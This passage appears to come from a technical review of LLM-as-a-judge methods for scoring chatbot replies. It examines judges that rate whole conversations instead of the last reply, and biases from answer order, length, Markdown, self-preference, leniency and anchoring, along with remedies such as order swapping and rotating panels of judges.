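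*CounselTraj* (2026) gives the judge one counselling history and several candidate replies to the client, with an instruction to evaluate only the current response, "not the dialogue history itself". *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) puts the words "last response (completion)" in bold in one prompt. These instructions suggest that researchers consider the error plausible, but they are weak evidence that it occurs, because people also add precautions against problems they have never seen. The MT-Bench instruction to focus on the second question is also weak evidence, because the mistake reported there was GPT-4 confusing two assistants' earlier answers.

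The clearest report of a judge rating the wrong thing describes the reverse error, where the judge rates individual replies instead of the whole conversation. In *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation* (2023), the prompt asked ChatGPT to give a dialogue a single score from 1 to 5. Sometimes ChatGPT scored each response separately, and the researchers averaged those scores. They noticed the error because the output contained several scores instead of one. A judge that rates the whole conversation when asked to rate the last reply still returns a single score, which may be why that error is so rarely reported.

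*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether earlier replies distract a judge, though it mainly tested whether chatbots answer better when they can see their own earlier replies. Four models answered messages from real conversations, once with the full history and once with only the user's earlier messages. A GPT-5 judge read the full history, compared the two answers, and rated those written without the earlier replies modestly worse in quality.

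Because the earlier replies might also distract the judge, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a GPT-5 judge that saw only the user's messages. This time, the two kinds of answers often did about equally well. Perhaps the first judge had favoured answers that resembled the earlier replies. But the second judge also lacked evidence it sometimes needed. In one conversation, the user asks for references and then writes, "The second one is not working." Without seeing the list, a judge can't tell whether the chatbot replaced the right reference.

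The experiment shows that earlier replies affect GPT-5's verdicts, but not whether they mislead it. It also can't show whether a bad earlier turn lowers a score, because both answers followed the same turns.

### Why the error is hard to see in correlations

A judge can agree well with people even if it rates the whole conversation when it was meant to rate one reply. *ComperDial* (Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues, 2024) collected replies from 97 chatbots and two people to the same 15 conversations of seven turns each. Six trained raters scored the individual replies and, in a separate task, each set of seven replies as a whole.

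Wakaki and colleagues averaged the seven reply ratings in each conversation and compared the average with the rating of the whole conversation. The Spearman correlation was 0.83 across conversations and 0.97 across the 99 chatbots and people. A team that only wants to rank chatbots could therefore have a judge that rates the whole conversation instead of the last reply and never notice the error.

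The error matters more for individual conversations. In one of them, the systems play a fashion model who is talking to a fruit seller, and the two kinds of rating put systems (a) and (b) in opposite orders:

| System | Average rating of its replies | Rating of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | 2.86 | 3.67 |
| (b) | 3.76 | 3.00 |
| (c) | 4.10 | 4.67 |

System (b) writes long replies. When the seller names the price of some strawberries, it buys a box, praises balanced diets, thanks the seller for the support and mentions its runway appearances and fishing adventures. One reply like this may be acceptable, but seven in a row are tiresome. A judge that rated the whole conversation would mark down each reply for this pattern, which no single reply shows.

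### Possible causes

One possible cause is a prompt that mixes instructions about the last reply with instructions about the whole conversation. A prompt in *BoRP* (2026) tells the judge to score only the final agent response. Later it tells the judge to focus on "the main thread of the dialogue and the final outcome", and to give a high score for a good ending if several scores seem to fit. If a chatbot solves the user's problem in its third message and ends with a pointless fourth one, the judge should give a low score under the first instruction but a high score under the later ones.

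Score descriptions can cause the same confusion. Wakaki and colleagues wrote a GPT-4 prompt for rating how human-like a single reply is, but described the lowest score as meaning that the reply is incoherent and "the conversation does not make sense". This may make it unclear how to score a sensible reply to a conversation that was already confused. Whether such descriptions change scores in practice is unknown. Clear wording doesn't always prevent the confusion either, since ChatGPT sometimes scored single replies even though the prompt plainly called for a rating of the dialogue.

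Some criteria can apply to either a single reply or a whole conversation. "Coherence" can describe how well a reply fits the conversation or how well all the turns fit together, and "engaging" can describe either one. Wakaki and colleagues gave their human raters the same six aspects for both tasks, with extra guidance for whole conversations. If a judge relies mainly on the name of a criterion, as GPT-3.5 seemed to in the study by Hu and colleagues, the name doesn't specify which meaning applies. It is safer to mention the reply in the question, for example, "Does the reply under test agree with what the user said earlier?"

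The length of the history may also lead the judge to rate the whole conversation. In Topical-Chat, the history makes up over 90% of the conversation text that the judge reads. But the evidence on long inputs mostly concerns a different error, ignoring the history. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) cites research in which long conversations made evaluation less accurate because models lose track of text in the middle. That would make a judge miss that the user is vegetarian, but it wouldn't make the judge lower reply A's score for bad grammar in message 4.

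In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), crowdworkers rated a chatbot's messages one by one and then rated the whole conversation. Their final ratings tended to follow their ratings of later messages more closely than those of earlier ones, so recent messages may have more influence. If language models behave similarly, a clumsy message just before the last reply would lower the overall rating more than one at the start of the conversation.

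Finally, the judge may rate the whole conversation because the prompt doesn't clearly mark where the history ends and the reply begins. The prompts in *BoRP* and in Shil and Samui's GPT-4o experiment leave the reply at the end of the transcript and call it the final or last reply. Testing this explanation would require two prompts that differ only in how they mark the reply.

### Finding the faulty turn: RankJudge

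A judge can keep an earlier mistake out of the last reply's score only if it can tell which reply contains the mistake. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 21 judges.

GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations in which a user asks a chatbot about a machine-learning paper, biomedical research or a company's annual report. In one conversation of each pair, exactly one of the chatbot's replies has a planted flaw. There are seven types of flaw, such as contradicting an earlier reply, forgetting an instruction or refusing to answer a question that the document answers. In the other conversation, the chatbot handles a similar situation well. Of the 1,200 pairs, 652 remained after automatic checks and the removal of pairs that were unreliable or got the same result from every judge.

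The judge has to name the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. It gets credit only if all three are right. Tang and colleagues turn the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Each judge has a rating R for skill and each pair of conversations has a rating D for difficulty. The probability that the judge gets everything right is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

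The hardest type of flaw is a failure to ask for clarification when the user's question is ambiguous. These pairs have a median rating of 1525, while pairs with an unnecessary refusal have a median of 849. Putting these values into the formula gives the approximate chance of a fully correct answer for a typical pair:

| Judge | Elo rating | Missing clarification | Unnecessary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
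| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 88% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b, a small open model | 762 | 1% | 38% |

GPT-5.5 has an advantage because it wrote the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place, and Opus rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

These ratings combine the three parts of the answer. Tang and colleagues show the parts separately for one pair, in which a chatbot gives an evasive answer about the risks facing Monsanto, an agricultural company:

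| Part of the answer | Judges that got it right (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Better conversation | 17 |
| Turn with the flaw | 15 |
| Type of flaw | 21 |
| All three | 13 |

Four judges chose the right conversation but named the third turn as the worst instead of the second. Two of the 15 correct answers about the turn were right only by luck. The prompt asks for the worst turn of the conversation that the judge rejected, and two judges, including GPT-5.5, rejected the flawless conversation and named its turn 2. The perfect result for the type of flaw is limited evidence of skill, because the right answer was "evasion", which weak judges choose far too often anyway.

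One pair isn't enough to tell how common each mistake is. But across the whole test, the ranking of the judges barely changed when Tang and colleagues dropped the requirement to label the type of flaw (a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the original ranking). The large differences between judges are therefore not just due to how well they label flaws.

In a further experiment with 100 pairs, the judges saw one conversation at a time and scored it from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher than the flawed ones, but the gap was below 1 point for the three weakest judges. A large gap is correct because the judges were prompted to rate the whole conversation and to give 7 or above only to conversations without a real flaw.

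The same gap shows how much the whole-conversation error could distort scores. If a strong judge rated the whole conversation instead of the last reply, one flawed earlier turn could lower a perfect reply's score by several points. A weak judge would lower it less, but only because it often misses the flaw. RankJudge doesn't show how often judges make this error, since it didn't ask them to rate a reply on its own.

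### A test with four conversations

A team can measure the error by changing an earlier message and the last reply independently. For the restaurant example, this takes four versions of the conversation. Message 4 is either clean ("Congratulations! How is it going?") or clumsy ("Congratulation! How it is going?"), and the last reply is either A or B. The team asks the judge to rate only the last reply, for how well it fits what the user has said.

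Here are invented average scores from 50 conversations treated in this way:

| | Good reply | Bad reply | Effect of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean earlier message | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Clumsy earlier message | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Effect of the earlier message | 1.2 | 1.2 | |

Replacing a bad reply with a good one raises the score by 1.5 points, and cleaning up the earlier message raises it by 1.2, although the second effect should be close to zero. As a result, a good reply after a clumsy message scores 3.4, hardly more than a bad reply after a clean one (3.1). If a reply needs a 4 to pass, a typical good reply will fail when it follows a clumsy message.

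The test works only if the earlier flaw doesn't change what a good reply would be. Suppose the clumsy message had been "Congratulations! I know some great steakhouses for you." A reply that recommends Green Table without acknowledging that mistake is slightly worse than one that apologises. Some of the drop in reply A's score would then be fair, and the team couldn't tell how much was the judge's error. A confusing question from the chatbot would cause a different problem, because a real user would have asked what it meant.

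Small grammar mistakes and awkward word order are safer choices for the flaw in the chatbot's earlier message. The user's messages should be identical in both conversations, and the two versions of the chatbot's message should have about the same length and content. The last reply shouldn't share the flaw, because the judge could reasonably lower its rating for repeating an odd phrase. To check the design, a few people can rate the good reply after each version of the earlier message, with different people seeing each version. If their ratings are also lower after the flawed version, the flaw may be more relevant than it seemed.

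The bad reply should be bad because of something in the history. Reply B is, but "Sounds fun!" is bad because it plainly fails to answer the last message. If "Sounds fun!" were the bad reply, a judge that ignored the history would get a perfect result, with a large effect for the reply and none for the earlier message. That judge would give reply B about the same score as the good reply.

Fifty conversations are enough to find a large effect. For each conversation, the team subtracts the score after the clumsy message from the score after the clean one. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, their average has a standard error of 0.14 (1 divided by the square root of 50). An average difference of 1.2 is then very unlikely to be chance, but one of 0.2 could be. A third version of the earlier message, reworded but no worse, shows how much the score changes after any edit.

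A rougher version of this test could use existing data. In *SIT-Eval*, Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026) generated 500 maths-tutoring conversations in which half of the tutor's replies break a teaching rule, such as not giving away the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each reply against the rules that applied to it and was right in 84.4% of 3,145 decisions. False alarms outnumbered missed violations by 2.36 to 1.

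If the judge wrongly flags good replies more often after a bad reply than after a good one, the earlier fault may be affecting its verdict. This comparison is weaker evidence than the four-way test, because a tutor that has just given away the answer may need to do something different next.

### What might fix it

None of the remedies below seems to have a published test against this error, so after each change a team should repeat both the four-way test and the check that replaces "I'm vegetarian" with "I love steak". A prompt that makes the judge ignore the history would remove the effect of the clumsy message, but it would also let reply B pass.

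Giving the reply its own heading and telling the judge to rate nothing else takes almost no effort, so it is sensible even without direct evidence that it helps. The improvements that Wakaki and colleagues made to two older prompts don't show that it helps, because those prompts already had separate headings. After the changes, GPT-4's Spearman correlation with human ratings of single replies rose from 0.547 to 0.615 for one prompt and from 0.237 to 0.681 for the other. The biggest change was in the question, because the prompt that reached only 0.237 asked how engaging a reply was, while the people had rated overall quality.

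Some evaluation software can only send a complete transcript, but a script can repeat the last reply after it, under its own heading. This puts the reply next to the instructions. The judge may mark the chatbot down for repetition, so the prompt should explain that the second version is a copy. Removing the reply from the transcript is better where the software allows it.

A team can also require the judge to quote the words in the reply that justify its score. For reply B, the judge might quote "The steaks are superb", along with "I'm vegetarian" from the history to show the conflict. A script can then check that the first quotation comes from the reply, which would catch the error if the judge quoted "How it is going?" to explain a low score for reply A.

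Having the judge quote the reply is more useful for finding this error than for preventing it, because the judge can quote the right words after other parts of the conversation have already influenced its score. RankJudge also gives a reason not to expect too much from extra instructions. Tang and colleagues wrote four new prompts for Claude Opus 4.7, with hints, decision rules and structured reasoning. None of them made it as accurate as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was with the original prompt. Those prompts dealt mainly with confusion between types of flaw, so a simple instruction about which reply to rate might still help.

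Another option is to show the judge less of what the chatbot wrote. Aliannejadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 no history when it rated naturalness, so earlier messages could not affect the score. For criteria that do need the history, a script could keep the user's messages in full and replace each earlier chatbot message with a one-sentence summary. The judge would still see the word "vegetarian" without most of the chatbot's earlier clumsy wording.

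Huang and colleagues tried such summaries with models that write replies, but not with the judge. The models' results were often better than with the full history. But summaries can leave out what the judge needs, such as the list that "The second one is not working" refers to.

Scoring the history on its own gives a baseline for measuring the error. Suppose the judge gives the clean history a 4.5 and the clumsy history a 2.1, a difference of 2.4 points. In the four-way test, the last reply's score differed by 1.2 points, so about half of the difference between the histories carried over to the reply's score.

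In ordinary conversations, good chatbots tend to write both good histories and good replies, so the two scores should be related even if the judge is perfect. Subtracting the history score to remove the history's effect on the judge would therefore penalise the better chatbots. The baseline is informative only when the quality of the reply doesn't depend on the quality of the history, as in the four-way test.

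The most dependable way to compare chatbots is to give them all the same history. In the invented results, the clumsy earlier message lowers both replies' scores equally, so the good reply still beats the bad one by 1.5 points. *CounselTraj* uses this design, and so do Wakaki and colleagues, whose chatbots all continued conversations that people had written.

A shared history doesn't correct the scores, so it doesn't help a team that blocks every reply below a 4. It can also fail when a very poor history pushes both scores to the bottom of the scale, where the judge can't rate the worse reply any lower. And a chatbot that always continues someone else's conversation never has to deal with its own mistakes, so a team still needs conversations the chatbot has conducted from the start to find out how well it recovers from them.

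## Length, style, order and other biases in the scores

A judge can rate the right reply on the right criterion and still be influenced by something that shouldn't count, such as the reply's length. An influence that pushes scores the same way every time is a bias. Averaging more runs doesn't remove it, just as it doesn't correct for a judge that rates the whole conversation. Most of the evidence comes from pairwise comparisons of long answers or from single scores for news summaries, so it applies only partly to short chat replies.

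### Which reply comes first

Order bias is a tendency to prefer a reply because of its place in the prompt. It affects pairwise comparison but not single scoring, where the judge sees only one reply.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 answered each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

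| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Part of Claude-v1's bias was towards the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%.

Pairs this similar are a hard test, because even people sometimes can't tell which answer is better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also found order bias mostly in close pairs, when judges compared how easy texts are for students to understand. A judge would probably prefer the vegetarian restaurant to the steakhouse in either order, but order could easily determine its choice between two good vegetarian restaurants.

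The usual remedy for order bias is to have GPT-4 compare each pair of replies twice, with the order reversed the second time. A reply wins only if GPT-4 picks it both times, and anything else counts as a tie. This doubles the cost. In a large comparison of two chatbots, randomising the order for each pair is cheaper, and the bias then adds noise without favouring either chatbot.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. The researchers weren't sure the verdicts became more accurate, and kept the prompt without examples.

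Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their choices, and a newer model is not always less biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on MT-Bench in March and April 2026, with reasoning switched off where models had it. They showed every pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.5 for GPT-4o, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

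A judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others can score close to zero on this measure. The share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped counts both kinds of bias. Among 16 of the judges, the median share was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports much higher rates for three smaller models, from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

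Whether a judge favours the first or second answer can depend on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, the same model favoured the second text in 273 of the 329 pairs where order affected its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such pairs, although its gap in the test by Norman and colleagues was only 4.1 points. Swapping the order in a sample of one's own pairs is therefore a better guide to a judge's bias than a published figure.

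### Longer replies

Length bias is a tendency to prefer longer replies even when the extra words add nothing. It can affect single scoring and pairwise comparison, though most of the experiments are pairwise.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested LLM judges with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the new version was placed before the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-4 failed in 8.7% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed in 91.3%.

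GPT-4 clearly did better than the other two. It failed on two of 23 answers (8.7%), a sample so small that its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%.

The result says little about short chat replies, which rarely contain a list to repeat. Padding in a chat is more likely to look like this version of reply A:

> "Great question! The right restaurant can really make a Friday. Try Green Table on Mill Street. Everything is vegetarian and they take bookings for Friday. Let me know if you need anything else!"

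The additions contain no information, but some users may find them friendly, so a higher score for engagingness isn't necessarily a mistake. In single scoring, the judge also can't compare the padded reply with the shorter one. Longer chat replies are often better, as reply A's 15 words are better than "Sounds fun!", so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias. A better test is to pad 50 good replies and have both the judge and a few people score the two versions separately.

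Two recent studies of length bias disagree. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict and found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The length score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The formatting score is calculated the same way, comparing answers with Markdown (headings, bold text and bullet points) to answers without it.

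| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, Norman and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.001. Soumik's pairs are better evidence because they were built to differ only in length, whereas the MT-Bench answers also differ in quality. Norman and colleagues warn that their result comes from a single prompt and one way of measuring length. In the paper's list of main claims, Soumik writes that all five judges preferred shorter answers, but this contradicts the paper's figures and may be left over from an earlier draft.

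The judges detected missing content. When Soumik cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length, every judge preferred the original at least 88% of the time.

One possible remedy is to address padding in the prompt. Li, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, had GPT-4o score chatbot replies from 0 to 10 on several criteria. In their prompts, they told it not to reward unnecessary verbosity, and in one they also told it to give lower scores for repetition, long preambles and generic disclaimers. A short reply that fully answers the question should score higher than a long, redundant one that is equally correct.

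Li and colleagues used these prompts to compare chatbots trained on different data, so their results don't show whether the instruction changed the scores. GPT-4o had almost no length bias in Soumik's test, and the instruction might make it underrate replies that need to be long. The prompts also include conciseness in the definitions of several criteria, such as content, grammar and naturalness. The padded version of reply A could lose points three times for one fault. Making conciseness a separate criterion would be cleaner.

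### Formatting

Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers in Markdown to the same content in plain prose. Two annotators judged 30 of the pairs to check whether people share this preference. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. Two annotators are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap between them and most of the judges is large.

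Soumik tested only pairwise comparison. The same preference for bold text and bullet points could also raise single scores, since the formatting is visible without a second reply. The simplest remedy is to convert every reply to plain text before judging. If formatting matters to users, it can have its own criterion.

### The judge's own writing

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate text higher because it wrote that text. Some judges may also favour text by related models, or machine-written text in general. Any of these preferences could affect both single scoring and pairwise comparison.

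Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval for a bias toward machine-written text by having GPT-4 give single scores to news summaries. Freelance writers had written some of the summaries and GPT-3.5 the others, and people had compared the two. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores whether people had preferred the machine's summary, preferred the human's, or seen no difference.

The differences were small, with all the averages between 3.75 and 4. People hardly agreed on which summaries were better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07), so their preferences are a weak standard. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries and GPT-4 judged them, so the experiment doesn't directly test self-preference.

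In the pairwise tests from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4's own answers had a 10% higher win rate when GPT-4 judged them than when people did. For Claude-v1, the difference was 25%. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the judges were biased towards their own answers.

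More data alone wouldn't settle the question. A judge that can't solve a problem will often fail to notice that its own answer is wrong, and it might be fooled just as easily by another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured the probability that the judge would still choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with one by another model that was also worse than the competitor's:

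self-preference = P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses another model's worse answer)

Suppose a judge picks its own bad answer 40% of the time and another model's bad answer 35% of the time. An older test would count all 40 points as self-preference, while this one counts only the 5-point difference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, uncertainty about the answers explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

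Some self-preference remained on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, where the figure fell from 22.3% to 11.9% for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 43.5% to 22.9% for Gemma 2 9B. On a reading test, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 33.5% to below zero.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found that none of their three judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, significantly favoured its own replies in dialogue (p > 0.15). The judges rated the same 200 replies, which came from seven models that included the judges themselves. They decided whether each reply answered the user's latest request and also obeyed a rule from earlier in the conversation, such as always using three bullet points. The three agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89).

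With 200 replies from seven models, each judge rated only about 29 of its own, so the test could have missed a small bias. Counting bullet points is also less subjective than rating how engaging a reply is. According to the paper, GPT-5.4, the main judge, never evaluated itself, but it is one of the seven models, so it's unclear what GPT-5.4's result covers.

Single scores for more open-ended replies suggest a larger effect. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and score the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.47 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's, while the three other judges scored GPT-5.2's answers 0.16 points lower than Gemini's on average. GPT-5.2 may be scoring for different qualities rather than favoring its own answers, but a team choosing between these two chatbots would get opposite results from GPT-5.2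 and from the average of the three other judges.

Using a judge from a different company than the chatbots is therefore a sensible precaution. A different model from the same company may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family.

### Familiar wording

A judge model's apparent preference for its own answers may be a preference for predictable text. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a high probability to each next word. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most of the judges it tested favoured low-perplexity answers whether or not they had written them.

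Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in single scores for news summaries. Summaries that GPT-4 gave a 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 8.15 for those it gave a 2. When human experts gave the same scores, the averages were 6.36 and 6.80. Summaries that the experts rated highly were also slightly more predictable, but GPT-4's scores followed predictability much more closely.

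In a chat, this bias could lower the scores of replies with slang, dialect or an original joke. Stureborg and colleagues offer no specific remedy, so a team whose chatbot has an unusual style should include replies in that style when it compares the judge's scores with people's.

### Bunched and lenient scores

Judges often use only part of the scale. This mainly affects single scoring, where it produces ties and makes pass marks unreliable. When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for scores from 1 to 100, most of the 64,000 results fell between 70 and 100. Scores of 90 and 95 were far more common than 92, and the models almost never gave a score below 60, so in practice the scale had far fewer than 100 levels.

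The table shows the Kendall correlation between GPT-4's scores and the experts' for each of three scales, averaged over four criteria. GPT-4 gave the single ratings at a temperature of 0 and the ratings that were averaged at a temperature of 1.

| Scale | One rating | Average of ten ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1–10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1–100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

Averaging helped on the five-point scale but not on the longer ones. Stureborg and colleagues recommend a single rating from 1 to 10, without reasoning. A five-point scale with a description for each point worked well for Choi and colleagues, and it may still be a good choice because the two studies used different judges, texts and measures.

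Li and colleagues try to spread out the scores by prompting GPT-4o to use the full range and rarely give a 10. A judge that follows this too literally might lower the scores of good replies just to fill the range, so it is safer to describe what earns each score.

Leniency also differs between judges. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 8.39 out of 10 when Llama 3.3 70B scored them but 5.99 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. With a pass mark of 7, most of these answers would probably pass with one judge and fail with the other. Judges can also be too strict. In SODA-EVAL, for example, GPT-4 reported nonexistent faults. A team should set its pass mark from the scores its own judge gives to replies that people consider barely acceptable, and reset it whenever the judge changes.

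### Scores that influence one another

When a judge gives several scores in one answer, the earlier scores can bias the later ones towards them. Stureborg and colleagues call this anchoring. They asked GPT-4 to rate summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single answer. Experts' scores for coherence and consistency had a Pearson correlation of 0.315. GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.979, so its consistency scores added almost no information to its coherence scores.

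A criterion's position in the list also affected accuracy, but less. GPT-3.5's coherence scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.400 with the experts' when coherence came first and 0.368 when it came last. Using a separate prompt for each criterion avoids the problem. A team that can't use separate prompts should at least put the most important criterion first.

Scores from an earlier call can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

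The note lowered the average score by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The share of ratings at or above the pass mark fell by 14 and 22 percentage points, respectively. The note barely affected Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B. Adding the note affected GPT-4.1's ratings much more than changing the score in it did, so some of the drop may come from the attempt number, which appeared only with the score.

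Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the effect on scores. The reliable remedy is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt. If a team rates every reply in a conversation, the script should start a new prompt for each reply instead of continuing a chat that contains the judge's previous ratings.

### What the remedies gain and cost

Soumik compared eight remedies in pairwise tests with the same five judges. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the correct label under three of the remedies. The first figure in each cell is for 400 MT-Bench pairs with human preferences. The second is for about 200 LLMBar pairs, in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The combined remedy uses a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a swap of the answer order.

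| Judge | No remedy (1 call) | Swap (2 calls) | Reasoning (1 call) | Combined (2 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 73.4% | 66.5% / 62.3% | 65.4% / 76.4% | 65.7% / 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% / 74.0% | 58.8% / 70.0% | 65.2% / 87.0% | 69.5% / 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% / 83.5% | 66.7% / 76.0% | 66.2% / 83.5% | 65.5% / 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% / 80.0% | 68.2% / 78.5% | 65.5% / 83.0% | 71.0% / 81.0% |
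| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% / 66.5% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 66.0% / 70.5% | 69.5% / 53.5% |

Judging each pair in both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts disagree lowered accuracy for every judge on LLMBar. One answer in every LLMBar pair is better, so a tie is always wrong, and the rule turns some correct verdicts into ties. The rule helped slightly on MT-Bench, where human raters sometimes choose a tie. Swapping the order is still useful for finding order bias, but a team that needs a winner for every pair shouldn't treat each disagreement as a tie.

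The combined remedy brought the largest gains on MT-Bench, 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash. Both gains remained significant after correcting for the 20 statistical comparisons. None of GPT-4o's gains on MT-Bench were significant. Gemini Flash with the combined remedy was the most accurate set-up on MT-Bench and cost about $0.001 per comparison, compared with $0.015 for Claude.

A judge can agree better with people and still be biased. Claude's preference for Markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73 with the combined remedy and fell to 0.49 with reasoning alone. No remedy reduced length bias in all the judges. Swapping the order of replies is irrelevant when each reply is scored on its own, and whether the gains from reasoning carry over to that kind of scoring is untested here.

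### Rotating the judges

Using several judges can reduce the biases on which they differ, such as leniency. Having five judges rate every reply costs five times as much as using one. *CyclicJudge* instead uses one judge per reply and rotates through the panel. The script shuffles the questions, gives the first reply to judge 1, the second to judge 2 and so on, and returns to judge 1 after judge 5. Each judge then rates a fifth of every chatbot's replies, so lenient and strict judges affect all the chatbots' averages equally.

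Zhu and colleagues calculated how much this helps compared with picking a judge at random for each reply. For a chatbot with n questions and B judge calls per question, the variance of its average score, apart from the part due to the choice of questions, is

random judge: (σ²_reply + σ²_judge + σ²_rest) / (nB)

rotation: (σ²_reply + σ²_rest) / (nB)

Here σ²_reply is the variation between a chatbot's replies to the same question, σ²_judge is the variation in leniency between judges, and σ²_rest is everything else. For GPT-5.2's answers to MT-Bench, the three values were 0.076, 0.339 and 0.564. Rotation removes 0.339 of the total variance of 0.979, or 35%. Across the five chatbots, it reduced the variance by 27% to 40%.

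Zhu and colleagues also checked how often each method's top-rated chatbot differed from the full panel's, with five judge calls per question.

| Method | Different winner from the full panel |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each reply | 32.8% |
| All five judges on one reply per question | 27.2% |
| Rotation, with five replies per question | 20.0% |

On MindEval, which scores ten-turn mental-health support sessions, one judge named a different winner in 20% of cases, while the three other methods never did.

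Rotation needs no more judge calls than a single judge, but the costs differ because the price per call varies between models and the chatbot has to generate five replies per question to match the last row of the table. Rotation is also measured against the panel's own average, not human ratings. If all five judges favour Markdown, rotation preserves that bias.

The method is designed for comparing chatbots, and it can make scores for individual replies less comparable. One reply might get an 8 from a lenient judge while an equally good one gets a 6 from a strict judge. A team that blocks replies below a pass mark should have the same judge rate every reply, or have the whole panel rate each one.

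## Checking the judge against people and against damaged replies

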